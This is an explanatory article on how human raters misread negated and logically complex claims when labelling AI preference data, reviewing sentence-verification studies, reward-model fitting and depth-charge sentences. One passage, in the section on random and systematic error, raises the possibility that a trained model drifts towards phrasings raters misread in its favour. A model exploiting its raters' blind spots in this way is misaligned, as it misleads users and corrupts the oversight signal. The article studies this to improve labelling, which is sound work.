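# Human rater errors on negated and logically complex claims in preference data

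## Preference labels and the claims raters have to check

Developers train AI models partly on human judgements of their answers. A rater, a person paid to judge AI outputs, reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. That record is a preference label. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many of these labels and use its scores to train the model that people use.

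Suppose a user who is 32 weeks pregnant asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache. Response A includes the sentence "At 32 weeks, ibuprofen is not safe." Response B is identical except that it has "not unsafe" in place of "not safe." A is the better answer. The FDA, the US drug regulator, tells clinicians to limit prescribing nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen from week 20 of pregnancy and to avoid prescribing them after 30 weeks. It warns of rare but serious kidney problems in the unborn baby.

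A rater who skims may miss the "not" in both "not safe" (response A) and "not unsafe" (response B). A then seems to call the drug safe and B seems to call it unsafe, so a rater who knows that ibuprofen is a bad idea late in pregnancy will pick B, which reverses the correct label. Misreading only B does less damage. If the rater reads A correctly but takes "not unsafe" to mean "unsafe", both responses seem to give the same warning, and the rater chooses by tone or at random.

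Neither slip is visible in the data afterwards. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an entry in a preference dataset usually holds only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The textbook also cautions that, unlike answers in a mathematics dataset, these entries are not ground truth, because raters judge under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident but wrong answer.

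### How developers collect labels and fit a reward model

Developers often buy labels from a data vendor. According to Lambert's introduction to the training method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the buyer and vendor agree on a long instruction document full of corner cases, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the rater holds a conversation with the model and chooses between two possible replies. Comparison is the usual format partly because it is easy. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that people find it hard to sum up a complicated answer in one score and that rankings tend to be easier to collect.

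Raters often answer on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no midpoint and forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training, so a rater who leaned slightly towards B after rereading a confusing sentence produces the same label as one who was certain of B.

Both responses in a pair may be false. Lambert points out that the preferred response is only better than the alternative shown, for example because it is clearer or less wrong.

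Human labels remain in use. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. AI models now produce many preference labels too, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with the collection methods.

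To turn labels into scores, a developer typically takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. The standard link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point for A gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both does not change the probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, not as a claim that human values really are single numbers.

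Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the labels it has seen become as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, which Lambert gives as

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

and nudges the scores to make it smaller. Take the ibuprofen pair, and suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B. A correct label incurs a penalty of about 0.13, and the scores barely move. A reversed label incurs 2.13, and the pull on the score gap is about seven times as strong, in the wrong direction. One bad label among many good ones will still lose. But the procedure has no means of recognising it as bad, and a label that contradicts what the model has learned so far gets more weight in that step than one that agrees.

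If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, fitting it to enough data recovers the true scores behind the recorded labels. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces this result through a long line of statistical work. But when raters misread responses, those scores describe the responses the raters thought they saw.

### The claims in question

Five terms cover most of the sentences that cause trouble.

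| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Whether a claim is affirmative or negated | "The contract is binding" is affirmative; "The contract is not binding" is negated |
| Scope | The part of a sentence that a negation or quantifier applies to | In "The policy does not cover theft but does cover fire", "not" applies to theft only |
| Quantifier | An expression of amount | "At most three" in "Take at most three tablets a day" |
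| Double negative | Two negations in one claim, which in logic cancel out | "It is not illegal to record the call" |
| Conditional | A claim that holds only under a stated condition | "If the tenant is late with the rent, the landlord may charge a fee" |

Ordinary usage is sometimes looser than the logic. "Not illegal" often sounds a little weaker than "legal", as if the speaker had reservations. Many readers also take the conditional about rent to mean that a tenant who pays on time owes no fee, though that is not part of its literal meaning.

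Scope causes a difficulty of its own, because one string of words can have two scopes. "All the drugs are not safe" may mean that every one of the drugs is unsafe:

$$\forall x\,(\text{Drug}(x) \to \neg\,\text{Safe}(x))$$

Or "not" may apply to the whole claim that all the drugs are safe, in which case at least one is unsafe and the others may be fine:

$$\neg\,\forall x\,(\text{Drug}(x) \to \text{Safe}(x))$$

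If one of ten drugs is dangerous, "All the drugs are not safe" is false if it means "none are safe" and true if it means "not all are safe". The proverb "All that glitters is not gold" has the same form, and people take it to mean that not everything that glitters is gold. A writer can remove the ambiguity by moving "not" to the front, as in "Not all the drugs are safe". *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) describes "not" in this construction as combining with the quantifier and applying only to it.

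A similar problem appears in official medical writing. FDA's *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix* lists types of medicine that the juice can interfere with, including some statins, and then says the juice "does not affect all the drugs" in those categories. The intended meaning is that it affects some and not others, but a hurried reader could think it affects none of them. The list of affected medicines a few lines earlier rules out that reading. An AI response that copied the sentence without the list would give the reader less context for interpreting it correctly.

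### Four causes behind the same label

Misreading is only one possible reason for a rater to pick what looks like the wrong response. A rater misreads a claim by taking it to mean something other than its literal meaning, like the rater who saw "safe" where response A had "not safe".

Raters can also give the same label because they don't know the facts. A rater who reads both ibuprofen responses correctly but believes the drug is harmless throughout pregnancy will also choose B. A link to the FDA's advice would help this rater, but better wording would not.

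Some sentences have more than one legitimate reading. Suppose a response states that "all statins are not affected by grapefruit juice", meaning that some are and some are not. A rater who takes it to mean that no statin is affected will mark it as false. English allows that reading, and the claim is false on it, so the rater has made no error, even though the label goes against what the response was meant to convey. *FOL-Proof* (2026), which presents a tool for checking translations of English into logic, reports 42 such cases in one benchmark, all of the form "As are not B". The benchmark's answer key had "no A is a B", but the tool accepted translations meaning "not every A is a B" because its grammar of English also permits that reading. The paper classes these disagreements as conflicts over the preferred reading, while granting that people normally mean "no A is a B". Anyone who compiles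 correct answers for such sentences therefore has to decide how unlikely a permissible reading must be before it counts as a mistake.

Finally, a rater may understand a response completely and still mark it down for being hard to follow. "You may record the call" is better than "It is not the case that recording the call is not allowed", and a rater who prefers it has given a good label, because developers want raters to reward clarity.

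This discussion covers only misreading, though misreading is not sharply distinct from a dislike of unclear wording. When raters mark down a good response because they misread a sentence in it, the label is arguably still right, since users will misread the sentence too. That argument fails when the misreading makes a dangerous response look good, as with ibuprofen, because the label then rewards the wording that will mislead the next reader.

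### Random and systematic error

How much a misreading matters depends on whether other raters make the same one. Suppose each rater mislabels 10% of pairs, independently of the other raters and regardless of content. A majority vote of three raters is then wrong on 2.8% of pairs, and a vote of five on fewer than 1%, so collecting more labels per pair removes most of this random error. Even with one label per pair, errors that are equally common in both directions mostly shrink the gaps between the responses' scores and leave their order unchanged.

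Systematic errors push labels in the same direction on a recognisable kind of item. Suppose 60% of raters read an awkward double negative as its opposite. A majority vote of three raters is then wrong 65% of the time and a vote of five 68%, so each added pair of raters makes the result slightly worse. Lower error rates also do harm, but it is less visible. If 20% of raters misread a construction, always in favour of the response that contains it, voting will correct most individual comparisons. But a reward model fitted to single labels will score the construction too high, and collecting ten times as many labels will only estimate the inflated score more precisely.

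*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction more abstractly. It treats the human judge's answers as partly random. Repeating a question enough times averages out the random errors, but a judge who is systematically wrong about a question has to be asked different questions. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists limited attention and reasoning flaws among the reasons to expect systematic errors in training signals, and treats how to design rating schemes that minimise such errors as an open problem.

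The AISI post observes that people can be wrong on only a small fraction of ordinary questions and still be wrong on most of the questions that a trained system learns to ask them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation pressure leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If something like this holds for preference labels, a model could drift towards phrasings that raters misread in its favour, and a low average error rate would be little reassurance. This is an extrapolation, since the AISI post is about structured debates between AI systems and the other paper is about automated research.

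We need to know whether raters err more on negated and logically complex claims than on plain ones, in which direction they err, and whether the errors are large enough to matter for training. Negative wording does not always produce more errors. In *How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?* (2020), readers made more errors on the negative wording for six of nine quantifiers, and more on the affirmative wording for the other three. Most of the available measurements come from laboratory tasks in which people judge one sentence at a time against a picture or against what they already know. A rater instead compares two whole responses, often several paragraphs long, in which a "not" may decide the label or have no effect on it.

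## How often people misjudge a claim with one negation

In a classic sentence verification task from 1972, the psychologists Herbert Clark and William Chase showed people a star and a cross, one above the other, with a sentence such as "The star is above the cross" or "The star is not above the cross". People had to decide whether the sentence was true of the picture. The task requires no outside knowledge, so a wrong answer suggests a misreading or a slip rather than ignorance.

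In a recent version of the task, people misjudged 12% of negated sentences and 4% of affirmative ones. Most of the research focuses on response times because people make few errors on such easy material. Response times help explain how people check a negated claim, but only error rates are direct evidence about wrong labels, and slower responses do not always come with more errors.

### The two-step procedure

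One way to judge a negated sentence is the two-step procedure, in which a person checks the affirmative core (the sentence without "not") and then reverses the answer. Suppose the sentence is "The star is not above the cross" and the picture has the cross on top. The core, "The star is above the cross", is false, so the person answers "true". If the star is on top instead, the core is true and the person answers "false".

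People who first judge the affirmative core of a negated sentence and then reverse the answer should be slower on true negated sentences than on false ones. *Verifying Negative Sentences* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that in almost every sentence-verification experiment, people take longer to reject an affirmative sentence than to confirm it. A true negated sentence has a false core, which they must first reject, while a false one has a true core, which they can confirm faster. The reversal then takes about the same time in both cases.

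Clark and Chase made this into a precise model, which *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* (Rück, Dudschig and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. In the model, a person puts the sentence and the picture into a common format, for instance not[above(star, cross)] and above(cross, star), and compares them part by part. The answer starts as "true" and flips at every mismatch, and each flip takes time.

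| Sentence | Symbol on top | Mismatches | Course of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star is above the cross | Star | None | true |
| The star is above the cross | Cross | Order | true → false |
| The star is not above the cross | Star | Polarity | true → false |
| The star is not above the cross | Cross | Order and polarity | true → false → true |

Write $t$ for the time a true affirmative sentence takes, $m$ for the extra time when the order does not match, and $n$ for everything that negation adds. The predicted times are then

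$$T_{\text{aff, true}} = t, \quad T_{\text{aff, false}} = t + m, \quad T_{\text{neg, false}} = t + n, \quad T_{\text{neg, true}} = t + n + m$$

People take $m$ less time to judge an affirmative sentence when it is true than when it is false, but $m$ more time to judge a negated sentence when it is true. Researchers look for this crossover to tell whether people used two steps.

Carpenter and Just proposed a similar model in 1975 that also covers checking a sentence against what one knows, which is closer to a rater's job. Under this model, a rater who reads "At 32 weeks, ibuprofen is not safe" would first judge "ibuprofen is safe" to be false, then reverse that judgment and mark the full sentence true. A rater who forgot to reverse it would mark a correct warning as an error.

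### The one-step alternative

The other method is to work out what a negated sentence implies about the picture. If the star is not above the cross, the cross is above the star, and the reader can compare that with the picture directly. Readers who use this method judge true sentences faster than false ones, whether or not the sentence is negated.

In a 1961 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason had participants complete statements such as "__ is not an odd number". Those who could describe their technique said they had either ignored the "not" and then reversed their answer, or read "not odd" as "even".

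A group average can hide such a mixture. If people use two steps on a share $p$ of trials and one step on the rest, and a mismatch costs $m$ either way, the average gap between true and false negated sentences is

$$T_{\text{neg, true}} - T_{\text{neg, false}} = pm - (1-p)m = (2p-1)\,m$$

The gap disappears at $p = 0.5$. Many experiments have found no difference between true and false negated sentences, and Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants used both procedures.

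People's choice of method depends partly on how many possibilities the negation leaves open. "The door is not closed" leaves only an open door, whereas "The coat is not red" leaves every other colour, too many to picture easily. The star and the cross have a single opposite arrangement only because the experimenter never places them side by side. When Kroll and Corrigan added some side-by-side pictures in 1981, fewer participants used a one-step method. AI responses contain both kinds of claim, such as "not safe", which leaves one possibility, and "the usual dose is not 200 mg", which leaves many.

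Having time to read the sentence before seeing the picture also matters. Tversky (1975) showed people Hebrew versions of sentences like "stick isn't above ball", either together with a picture or before it. When the two appeared together, response times had the crossover that indicates two steps. When people had the sentence for five seconds before the picture, they answered true sentences faster than false ones, and negation no longer slowed them down, presumably because they had already worked out what to look for.

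In a 1980 experiment by Mathews, Hunt and MacLeod, participants chose how long to read each sentence. Some spent longer reading the negated sentences and then judged the picture quickly, with no delay from the negation. Others read quickly but took longer to judge the picture, and their times had the two-step pattern. Wang and colleagues call the quicker reading more superficial because these readers leave the "not" out of their interpretation until they see the picture. People with better visual abilities tended to use the one-step approach. None of this work shows that the one-step readers made fewer mistakes.

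### Error rates in Wang and colleagues' experiments

The third influence is context, which Wang and colleagues tested in two experiments. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and told them to answer as quickly and accurately as possible.

In Experiment 1a, which gave no context, each of 33 participants judged 64 sentences, such as "The apple is peeled" or "The apple isn't peeled", beside a picture of two objects, one peeled and one not. All the properties came in natural pairs, such as open and closed or folded and unfolded. The researchers excluded two participants who scored below 80%. The remaining 31 gave wrong answers on 6.2% of trials and were less accurate on negated sentences than on affirmative ones. They were also less accurate on true negated sentences than on false ones, with roughly half the odds of a correct answer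 according to the paper's statistical model. Truth made no significant difference to accuracy on affirmative sentences.

People took longer on negated sentences than on affirmative ones, and longer on false sentences than on true ones, with no significant crossover. They made the most errors on true negated sentences, but the times alone would suggest that these sentences posed no special problem and that most people used one step.

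In Experiment 1b, the researchers put a question before each sentence. They recruited 64 people and excluded seven for accuracy below 80%, leaving 57. Participants saw a question for 1.5 seconds. After it disappeared, they judged whether a short answer shown beside a picture was true. Half the questions were yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the apple peeled?", answered by "It is" or "It isn't". The other half asked "Which one is peeled?" or "Which one isn't peeled?", answered by "The apple". "It isn't" and "The apple" can therefore express the same negated claim, but the yes-or-no question draws attention to the possibility of a peeled apple.

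Participants misjudged 4% of affirmative claims and 12% of negated ones (accuracy of 0.96 and 0.88), across about 1,800 judgements of each polarity. Only polarity had a significant effect on accuracy. The type of question and the truth of the claim had no detectable effect, and the disadvantage of true negated claims in Experiment 1a did not recur. *The Processing of Negation and Polarity* (Dudschig, Kaup and colleagues, 2021), an overview of the journal issue that carried the study, states that accuracy showed the crossover after yes-or-no questions, but the study reports the crossover only for response times.

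The response times matched the predictions. After "Which one" questions, people judged true claims faster than false ones, whether the claims were affirmative or negated. After yes-or-no questions, true affirmative claims were still faster than false ones, but true and false negated claims took about equally long, 2.70 and 2.66 seconds. When the researchers sorted participants by their response times, 34 of the 57 showed a two-step pattern after yes-or-no questions but not after "Which one" questions. Another 13 seemed to use one step throughout, and the remaining ten were hard to classify. The shift between contexts in the same individuals partly answers critics of such sorting, who object that people with similar times may be using different methods.

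A user's prompt is often a yes-or-no question. "Is ibuprofen safe at 32 weeks?" followed by "It is not safe" closely resembles the condition in which most participants seemed to take two steps. If two-step checking caused most of the errors, that would be bad news for preference labels. Suppose everyone used two steps, judged the core wrongly 4% of the time, and forgot to reverse on a share $r$ of trials. The final answer is wrong when exactly one of the steps fails, so

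$$0.04\,(1-r) + 0.96\,r = 0.12$$

which gives $r \approx 0.087$, or one forgotten reversal in eleven or twelve negated sentences. But the "Which one" questions seemed to move people to one step without detectably lowering their error rate. Forgotten reversals are therefore unlikely to be the whole story. Some people may instead have lost hold of the "isn't" in a question that was no longer on the screen.

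Both experiments probably understate how often an unscreened group would err, because the researchers removed the least accurate people. In Experiment 1b they removed seven people, each of whom got more than 20% of answers wrong, while the other 57 averaged 7.6% errors across both polarities. Including the seven raises the overall error rate to at least 9%, or to about 12% if they were guessing. The 7.6% figure is the better guide to a labelling project if the data vendor screens its raters in a comparable way, and the higher figures are better if it doesn't.

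### Whether true negated claims are harder than false ones

Wang and colleagues found an extra penalty on true negated claims in one of two experiments. Such a penalty would systematically bias preference labels against good answers that contain a "not", because raters would wrongly reject correct negated statements, such as warnings, more often than they wrongly accepted incorrect ones.

Rück and colleagues found the same result while testing two explanations for why true negated sentences seem difficult. The first is word association. "Zebras are not stripy" is false but may be easy to process because "zebra" and "stripy" are associated, while the true sentence "Zebras are not dotted" lacks that help. The second is that true negated sentences tend to be unpredictable, since there are countless things that zebras are not.

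The researchers used coloured and patterned shapes to rule out associations, because nobody associates squares with blue in particular. They varied predictability by changing how many properties distinguished the two shapes on the screen. With a blue circle and a red square of the same size, "The circle is not..." almost has to end in "red". In a preliminary test, people completed the predictable negated sentences with the expected word 83.5% of the time. The ending was harder to guess if the shapes also differed in size or pattern.

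For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 50 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded ten: three for low accuracy, three for pressing one key throughout, two for responding too early and two for not being native English speakers. The other 40 saw each pair of shapes for a second before the sentence appeared. They were less accurate on negated sentences than on affirmative ones. Among negated sentences, they were less accurate on true ones than on false ones at every level of predictability. This gap was clearest where the endings were easiest to predict, which is the opposite of what the second explanation implies. Response times did not differ reliably between true and false negated sentences.

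In two of the three experiments, people rejected true negated claims more often than they accepted false ones, but in none were they reliably slower on average to judge the true ones. The largest, Experiment 1b of Wang and colleagues, found no reliable difference in errors, which is a reason to check for the asymmetry before building it into an estimate. Someone auditing a preference dataset should include both true and false claims, with and without negation, because an average over all negated claims could hide a bias against the true ones.

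Rück and colleagues also offer a speculative explanation, which is that people mostly use negation to report that something differs from what one would expect. "Zebras are not stripy" would be informative if it were true, while "Zebras are not dotted" is uninformative. Wason summed up the idea as "In real life negatives are false!" If uninformative denials cause the errors, raters may do better than laboratory participants on the negated claims in AI responses, since many of those claims correct a real misconception, but none of these studies tested this.

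### Error rates in other tasks

People made more errors on both affirmative and negated sentences when the sentences were closer in length to those in an AI response. In *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality*, Farshchi, Andersson and colleagues (2023) played recordings lasting about seven seconds to 32 native English speakers. One set of sentences described a new biography of Obama as "authorized", "not authorized" or "unauthorized", then said that its details were therefore correct or wrong. Listeners judged whether each sentence made logical sense.

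Participants misjudged 9% of affirmative sentences that made sense and 17% of those that did not. With "not", the error rate was 16% for both kinds of sentence. With "un-", it was 19% for sentences that made sense and 14% for the others. Negation significantly increased errors only on sentences that made sense, and "not" and "un-" did not differ reliably. Averaged over both kinds of sentence, negation added only about three percentage points. Some of the "errors" are debatable, because an unauthorized biography can be accurate. Still, searching for the word "not" to find risky claims could miss many of them, since "unauthorized" caused at least as many errors as "not authorized".

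Hald, Hocking and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Modality Switching Effects in Negated Sentences*, tested negated claims about everyday facts, such as "A marble isn't soft". Participants saw the words one at a time and then had three seconds to answer, with no instruction to hurry. They misjudged 14% to 16.5% of the claims, with no significant difference between true and false ones. The sample was only 11 students. The researchers did not report a matching error rate for affirmative sentences, so the share of errors due to negation is unknown. Some errors may also have come from the answer key, which counted "Rice isn't black" as true even though black rice exists.

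At the other extreme, *Can We Prepare to Negate?* (Dudschig and Kaup, 2020) reduced negation to a single reversal. Twenty people saw the German for "now left", "not left", "now right" or "not right" and pressed the matching key, so "not left" called for the right-hand key. They pressed the wrong key on 3.2% of the affirmative trials and 6.2% of the negated ones. The researchers varied the pause between "not" and the direction word from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds. A longer pause made people faster overall but did not shrink the difference between "not" and "now" in either response times or errors. Apparently, knowing that a negation is coming does not help until one knows what it negates. Tversky's participants did benefit from a head start, but they had the whole sentence.

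### Brain responses to negated sentences

Electrical recordings from the scalp show brain activity before a person answers. About 400 milliseconds after a meaningful word appears, the signal dips, and this dip, called the N400, is deeper when the word is unexpected. In 1983, Fischler and colleagues found a larger N400 at the end of "A robin is not a tree", which is true, than at the end of "A robin is not a bird", which is false. The response depended on whether the two nouns were related, as if the "not" were absent.

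To test whether the effect comes from absurd pairings like robins and trees, Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, used professions that resemble each other, as in "George Clooney is not a singer" and "George Clooney is not an actor". For affirmative sentences, the N400 was larger when the claim was false. For negated sentences, it was larger when the claim was true, as in the robin study, but the difference was not significant.

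Extra time can change how people process a negated sentence. *Dogs Cannot Bark* (Herbert and Kübler, 2011) describes an experiment in which people read a negated sentence and then saw a picture. After about 300 milliseconds, the N400 followed the affirmative core, but after 1.5 seconds it followed the truth of the whole sentence. Haase and colleagues summarise another study in which the negation came first ("It is not true that zebras are stripy") and extra time brought no such benefit. This fits the finding that extra time helps only once the whole claim is available.

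These results make it plausible that someone skimming a sentence takes in "ibuprofen" and "safe" and reacts to the pairing. They do not provide an error rate, because people can have the "wrong" N400 and still answer correctly a second later. Rück and colleagues also point to a circularity in the research. Some researchers assume that readers take in negation at once and test whether the N400 reflects it, while others use the N400 to test whether readers do take it in at once.

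### Whether context removes the cost

Researchers in this field disagree mainly about whether negation is hard in itself or only when the context gives no reason to expect it. On one view, people always understand "The door is not open" by first representing an open door and then rejecting it. Clark and Chase's model is an example of this view. The view is supported by the finding that "not left" remained difficult even though it has only one possible meaning and people had 300 chances to practise it.

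The opposing view is that readers understand the intended meaning directly when the context gives a reason for the negation. Without that context, they have to guess why anyone would deny the claim, which draws attention to the affirmative version. The best-known evidence comes from Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008). In sentences such as "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous", where a reader might well have expected danger, the N400 was larger for false statements than for true ones, whether the statements were affirmative or negated. When the sentences gave no such reason for the denial, for instance about whether bulletproof vests are dangerous, the difference disappeared for negated statements.

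Wang and colleagues take the second side. The same people changed their response pattern with the type of question, which is awkward for a theory in which everyone must process the affirmative core first. But the timing of the negation also differed between the questions. In "Which one isn't peeled?", the negated description appeared a second and a half before the picture, whereas in "Is the apple peeled?", answered by "It isn't", the negation appeared with the picture. The first condition therefore gave people a head start like the one in Tversky's experiment, which may explain part of the effect that Wang and colleagues attribute to context.

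It is also unclear how much context readers need to process a negated sentence more easily. Dudschig, Kaup and colleagues describe six experiments by Albu, Tsaregorodtseva and Kaup. Putting "contrary to expectations" in front of a negated sentence did not reduce the extra difficulty of negation, but spelling out the expectation beforehand or using the phrase after a longer story did. A passage that establishes what the reader might have believed therefore seems to be enough, while a stock phrase alone does not.

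Tanenhaus, Carroll and Bever also questioned whether the task measures understanding. In *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension* (1976), they argued that the models at best describe how people check sentences they have already understood. This is a serious objection to basing a theory of reading on the task, but it matters less for raters, who have to check claims as well as understand them.

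Nearly all the evidence in this debate consists of response times, reading times and brain responses, so it is of limited use for estimating label errors. Only one experiment covered here, Wang and colleagues' 1b, both varied context and reported accuracy, and it found no effect of context on errors. Its contexts were single questions, so a fuller passage might still help. But anyone who claims that surrounding text will protect raters from misreading a "not" is, for now, extrapolating from speed to accuracy.

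### Measured error rates and their limits

The table gives errors as percentages of answers. Where a single figure spans two columns, the study did not report separate rates for true and false claims.

| Study and judgement | Affirmative, true | Affirmative, false | Negated, true | Negated, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Experiment 1b: claim against picture | 4 (true and false together) | – | 12 (true and false together) | – |
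| Wang and colleagues, Experiment 1a: sentence against picture | 6.2 across all four conditions | No reliable difference from true | Highest | Lower than negated true |
| Rück and colleagues: sentence against shapes | Lower than negated overall | Lower than negated overall | Highest | Lower than negated true |
| Hald and colleagues: sentence against general knowledge | – | – | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Farshchi and colleagues, "not": sensible or not, in place of true or false | 9 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
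| Farshchi and colleagues, "un-": sensible or not, in place of true or false | 9 | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Dudschig and Kaup: key presses, neither true nor false | 3.2 | – | 6.2 | – |

The difference in error rates between negated and affirmative sentences is more useful than the raw rates, because people also press wrong keys and lose concentration on affirmative sentences. Not all of the 12% error rate in Experiment 1b is therefore due to negation. In studies that measured both kinds of sentence, negation added three to eight percentage points on average. That range is a reasonable first guess for a rater who is actually checking a particular negated claim, but applying it to preference labels is an extrapolation.

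The assumption that the rater is checking the claim may often be wrong. In most of these experiments half the sentences are negated, so participants know that the "not" matters. A rater comparing two long responses has no such warning and may never stop at the decisive sentence, so the laboratory error rates could be much too low for raters. On the other hand, the researchers told most participants to be quick, and they answered within a few seconds, while a rater who has minutes can reread. Measuring how much haste raises the error rate requires experiments that vary the time allowed.

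Participants in a picture task can see at a glance whether an apple is peeled, while a rater judging a claim about drug safety must rely on what they know or look up. A rater who is unsure of the facts may lean on the tone of the sentence, and no picture task can measure that. Nearly all of these studies also used native speakers of the language, but labelling workers may not be native speakers.

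A 12% error rate on negated claims does not mean that 12% of the labels are reversed. A rater can misread a "not" and still choose the better response for other reasons, or misread the same sentence in both responses, so that the error favors neither.

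## How often people misread double and multiple negatives

People make even more errors when a sentence contains more than one negation. *Processing Sentences With Multiple Negations* (de-Dios-Flores, 2019) describes a 1976 study in which Sherman had people verify sentences with one to five negative elements. Two were enough to increase both response times and errors considerably.

The two-step procedure gives a rough idea of how fast errors might grow. Suppose people judge the affirmative core wrongly 4% of the time and forget each reversal with probability $r = 0.087$, the value that fitted the 12% error rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment. With $n$ negations, the final answer is wrong when an odd number of these steps fail, which happens with probability

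$$E_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - (1 - 2 \times 0.04)(1 - 2r)^n\right]$$

That gives error rates of 12% for one negation, 19% for two, 24% for three and 29% for four. These figures are extrapolations, and forgotten reversals probably cause only some of the errors. However many negations a sentence contains, forgetting some of them at random can't raise the error rate above 50%. If well over half of readers get a sentence wrong, something else must be leading them to the wrong meaning.

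### Ordinary double negatives

Some double negatives seem to cause little trouble. De-Dios-Flores describes a study of brain responses to phrases such as "not impossible". The usual signs of difficulty disappeared when the context had led people to expect a negative. For example, "It's not impossible" is easy to follow if someone has just said "It's impossible". Like the other brain studies, this one provides no error rate.

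Sentences with two separate negative words are harder to read. De-Dios-Flores showed 28 native English speakers sentences one word at a time and gave them two seconds to say whether each was well-formed. They accepted more than 80% of sentences with one negation, such as "The authors that the critics recommended have never received acknowledgment". They accepted fewer than 30% of sentences with two, such as "No authors that the critics recommended have never received acknowledgment". That sentence is grammatical and, on reflection, clearly means that every recommended author has received acknowledgment at least once.

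Acceptance also fell, to a little over 60%, when the two negations were independent and in different clauses, as in "The authors that no critics recommended have never received acknowledgment". De-Dios-Flores suggests that readers are still working out the "no" when they reach "never". These participants were judging whether sentences were good English, so some may have understood a sentence but rejected it as ugly.

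When people misread a double negative, they may tend to take it as a single one. Some linguists argue that speakers of standard English do this when nothing in the context prepares them for two negations, much as people understand "I didn't say nothing" to mean "I said nothing". A reader could then mistake a warning for reassurance. "None of these drugs has never caused liver damage" means that every one has caused it at some point, but a reader who merges the negatives will conclude that none ever has. None of this work gives an error rate for ordinary double negatives in running text, so the 19% above remains a guess. Double negatives have confused respondents in opinion polls, which are closer to ordinary reading.

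### The literal meaning of a depth-charge sentence

"No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" sounds like sensible medical advice, but it literally means that we may ignore all head injuries. *A verbal illusion* (Wason and Reich, 1979) described this effect. Psycholinguists call such sentences depth-charge sentences, possibly because readers notice the problem only after a delay, just as the anti-submarine weapon explodes some time after it is dropped.

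"Alice is too old to drive" means that Alice is so old that she should not drive. Likewise, an injury that is "too trivial to be ignored" is so trivial that we should not ignore it, which is strange because triviality is normally a reason to ignore something. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" therefore means that no head injury is so trivial that we should not ignore it, so we may ignore every one, however trivial.

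The sentence contains four negative elements, only one of which looks like a negation.

| Word | Negative element |
|---|---|
| No | There is *no* such injury |
| too | So trivial that one should *not* |
| trivial | *Not* serious |
| ignored | *Not* given attention |

Three of them settle the advice. "Trivial" only determines which injuries the sentence draws attention to, and "No head injury is too severe to be ignored" gives the same permission. Leaving aside any other reasons for treating an injury, the logic is

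$$\neg\exists x\,(\text{Injury}(x) \wedge \neg\text{MayIgnore}(x)) \;\equiv\; \forall x\,(\text{Injury}(x) \to \text{MayIgnore}(x))$$

Changing the verb does reverse the advice. "No head injury is too trivial to be treated" is what most readers think they have read.

Wason and Reich compared "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" with "No missile is too small to be banned", which has the same structure. People correctly understand the missile sentence to mean that we may ban all missiles, however small, so grammar alone doesn't explain why they misread the other one. The sentences differ in plausibility, because it is reasonable to ban missiles but not to ignore head injuries.

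### Measured misreading rates

The highest error rate comes from *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions* (Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson, 2023), which asked 56 native English speakers questions such as "According to the sentence, should head injuries be ignored?" When the literal meaning was implausible, participants gave the literal answer only about 10% of the time. That figure covers depth-charge sentences and a variant with an extra "not", and participants seemed to do slightly better on the depth-charge sentences. Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people strongly agreed with the popular reading, so other topics might produce fewer errors. At a 90% error rate, a majority vote of three independent raters would be wrong 97% of the time.

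The same experiment included "No head injury is too trivial to not be ignored", whose literal meaning is sensible. About a quarter of the answers to sentences of this kind were wrong. A reader who lost track of the negatives and guessed from general knowledge would have answered correctly, so some readers evidently tried to work through the sentence and made a mistake.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested 40 depth-charge sentences for *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. Each native English speaker, recruited through Prolific, saw one sentence, a word at a time at two words per second, and then answered one question. Ten people answered each question, and 28.0% of the answers were correct. (The strongest AI models did much better.)

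The remaining 72% is not a pure misreading rate, because any answer that took longer than five seconds counted as wrong. If a share $t$ of all answers came too late, the error rate among the others was

$$\frac{0.72 - t}{1 - t}$$

If 10% of the answers were late, the error rate among the rest was 69%, and if 20% were late, it was 65%. Late answers would have to make up 44% of the total for the error rate among the rest to fall to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. So people probably misread most of these sentences, but unlike raters, they could not look back at the words.

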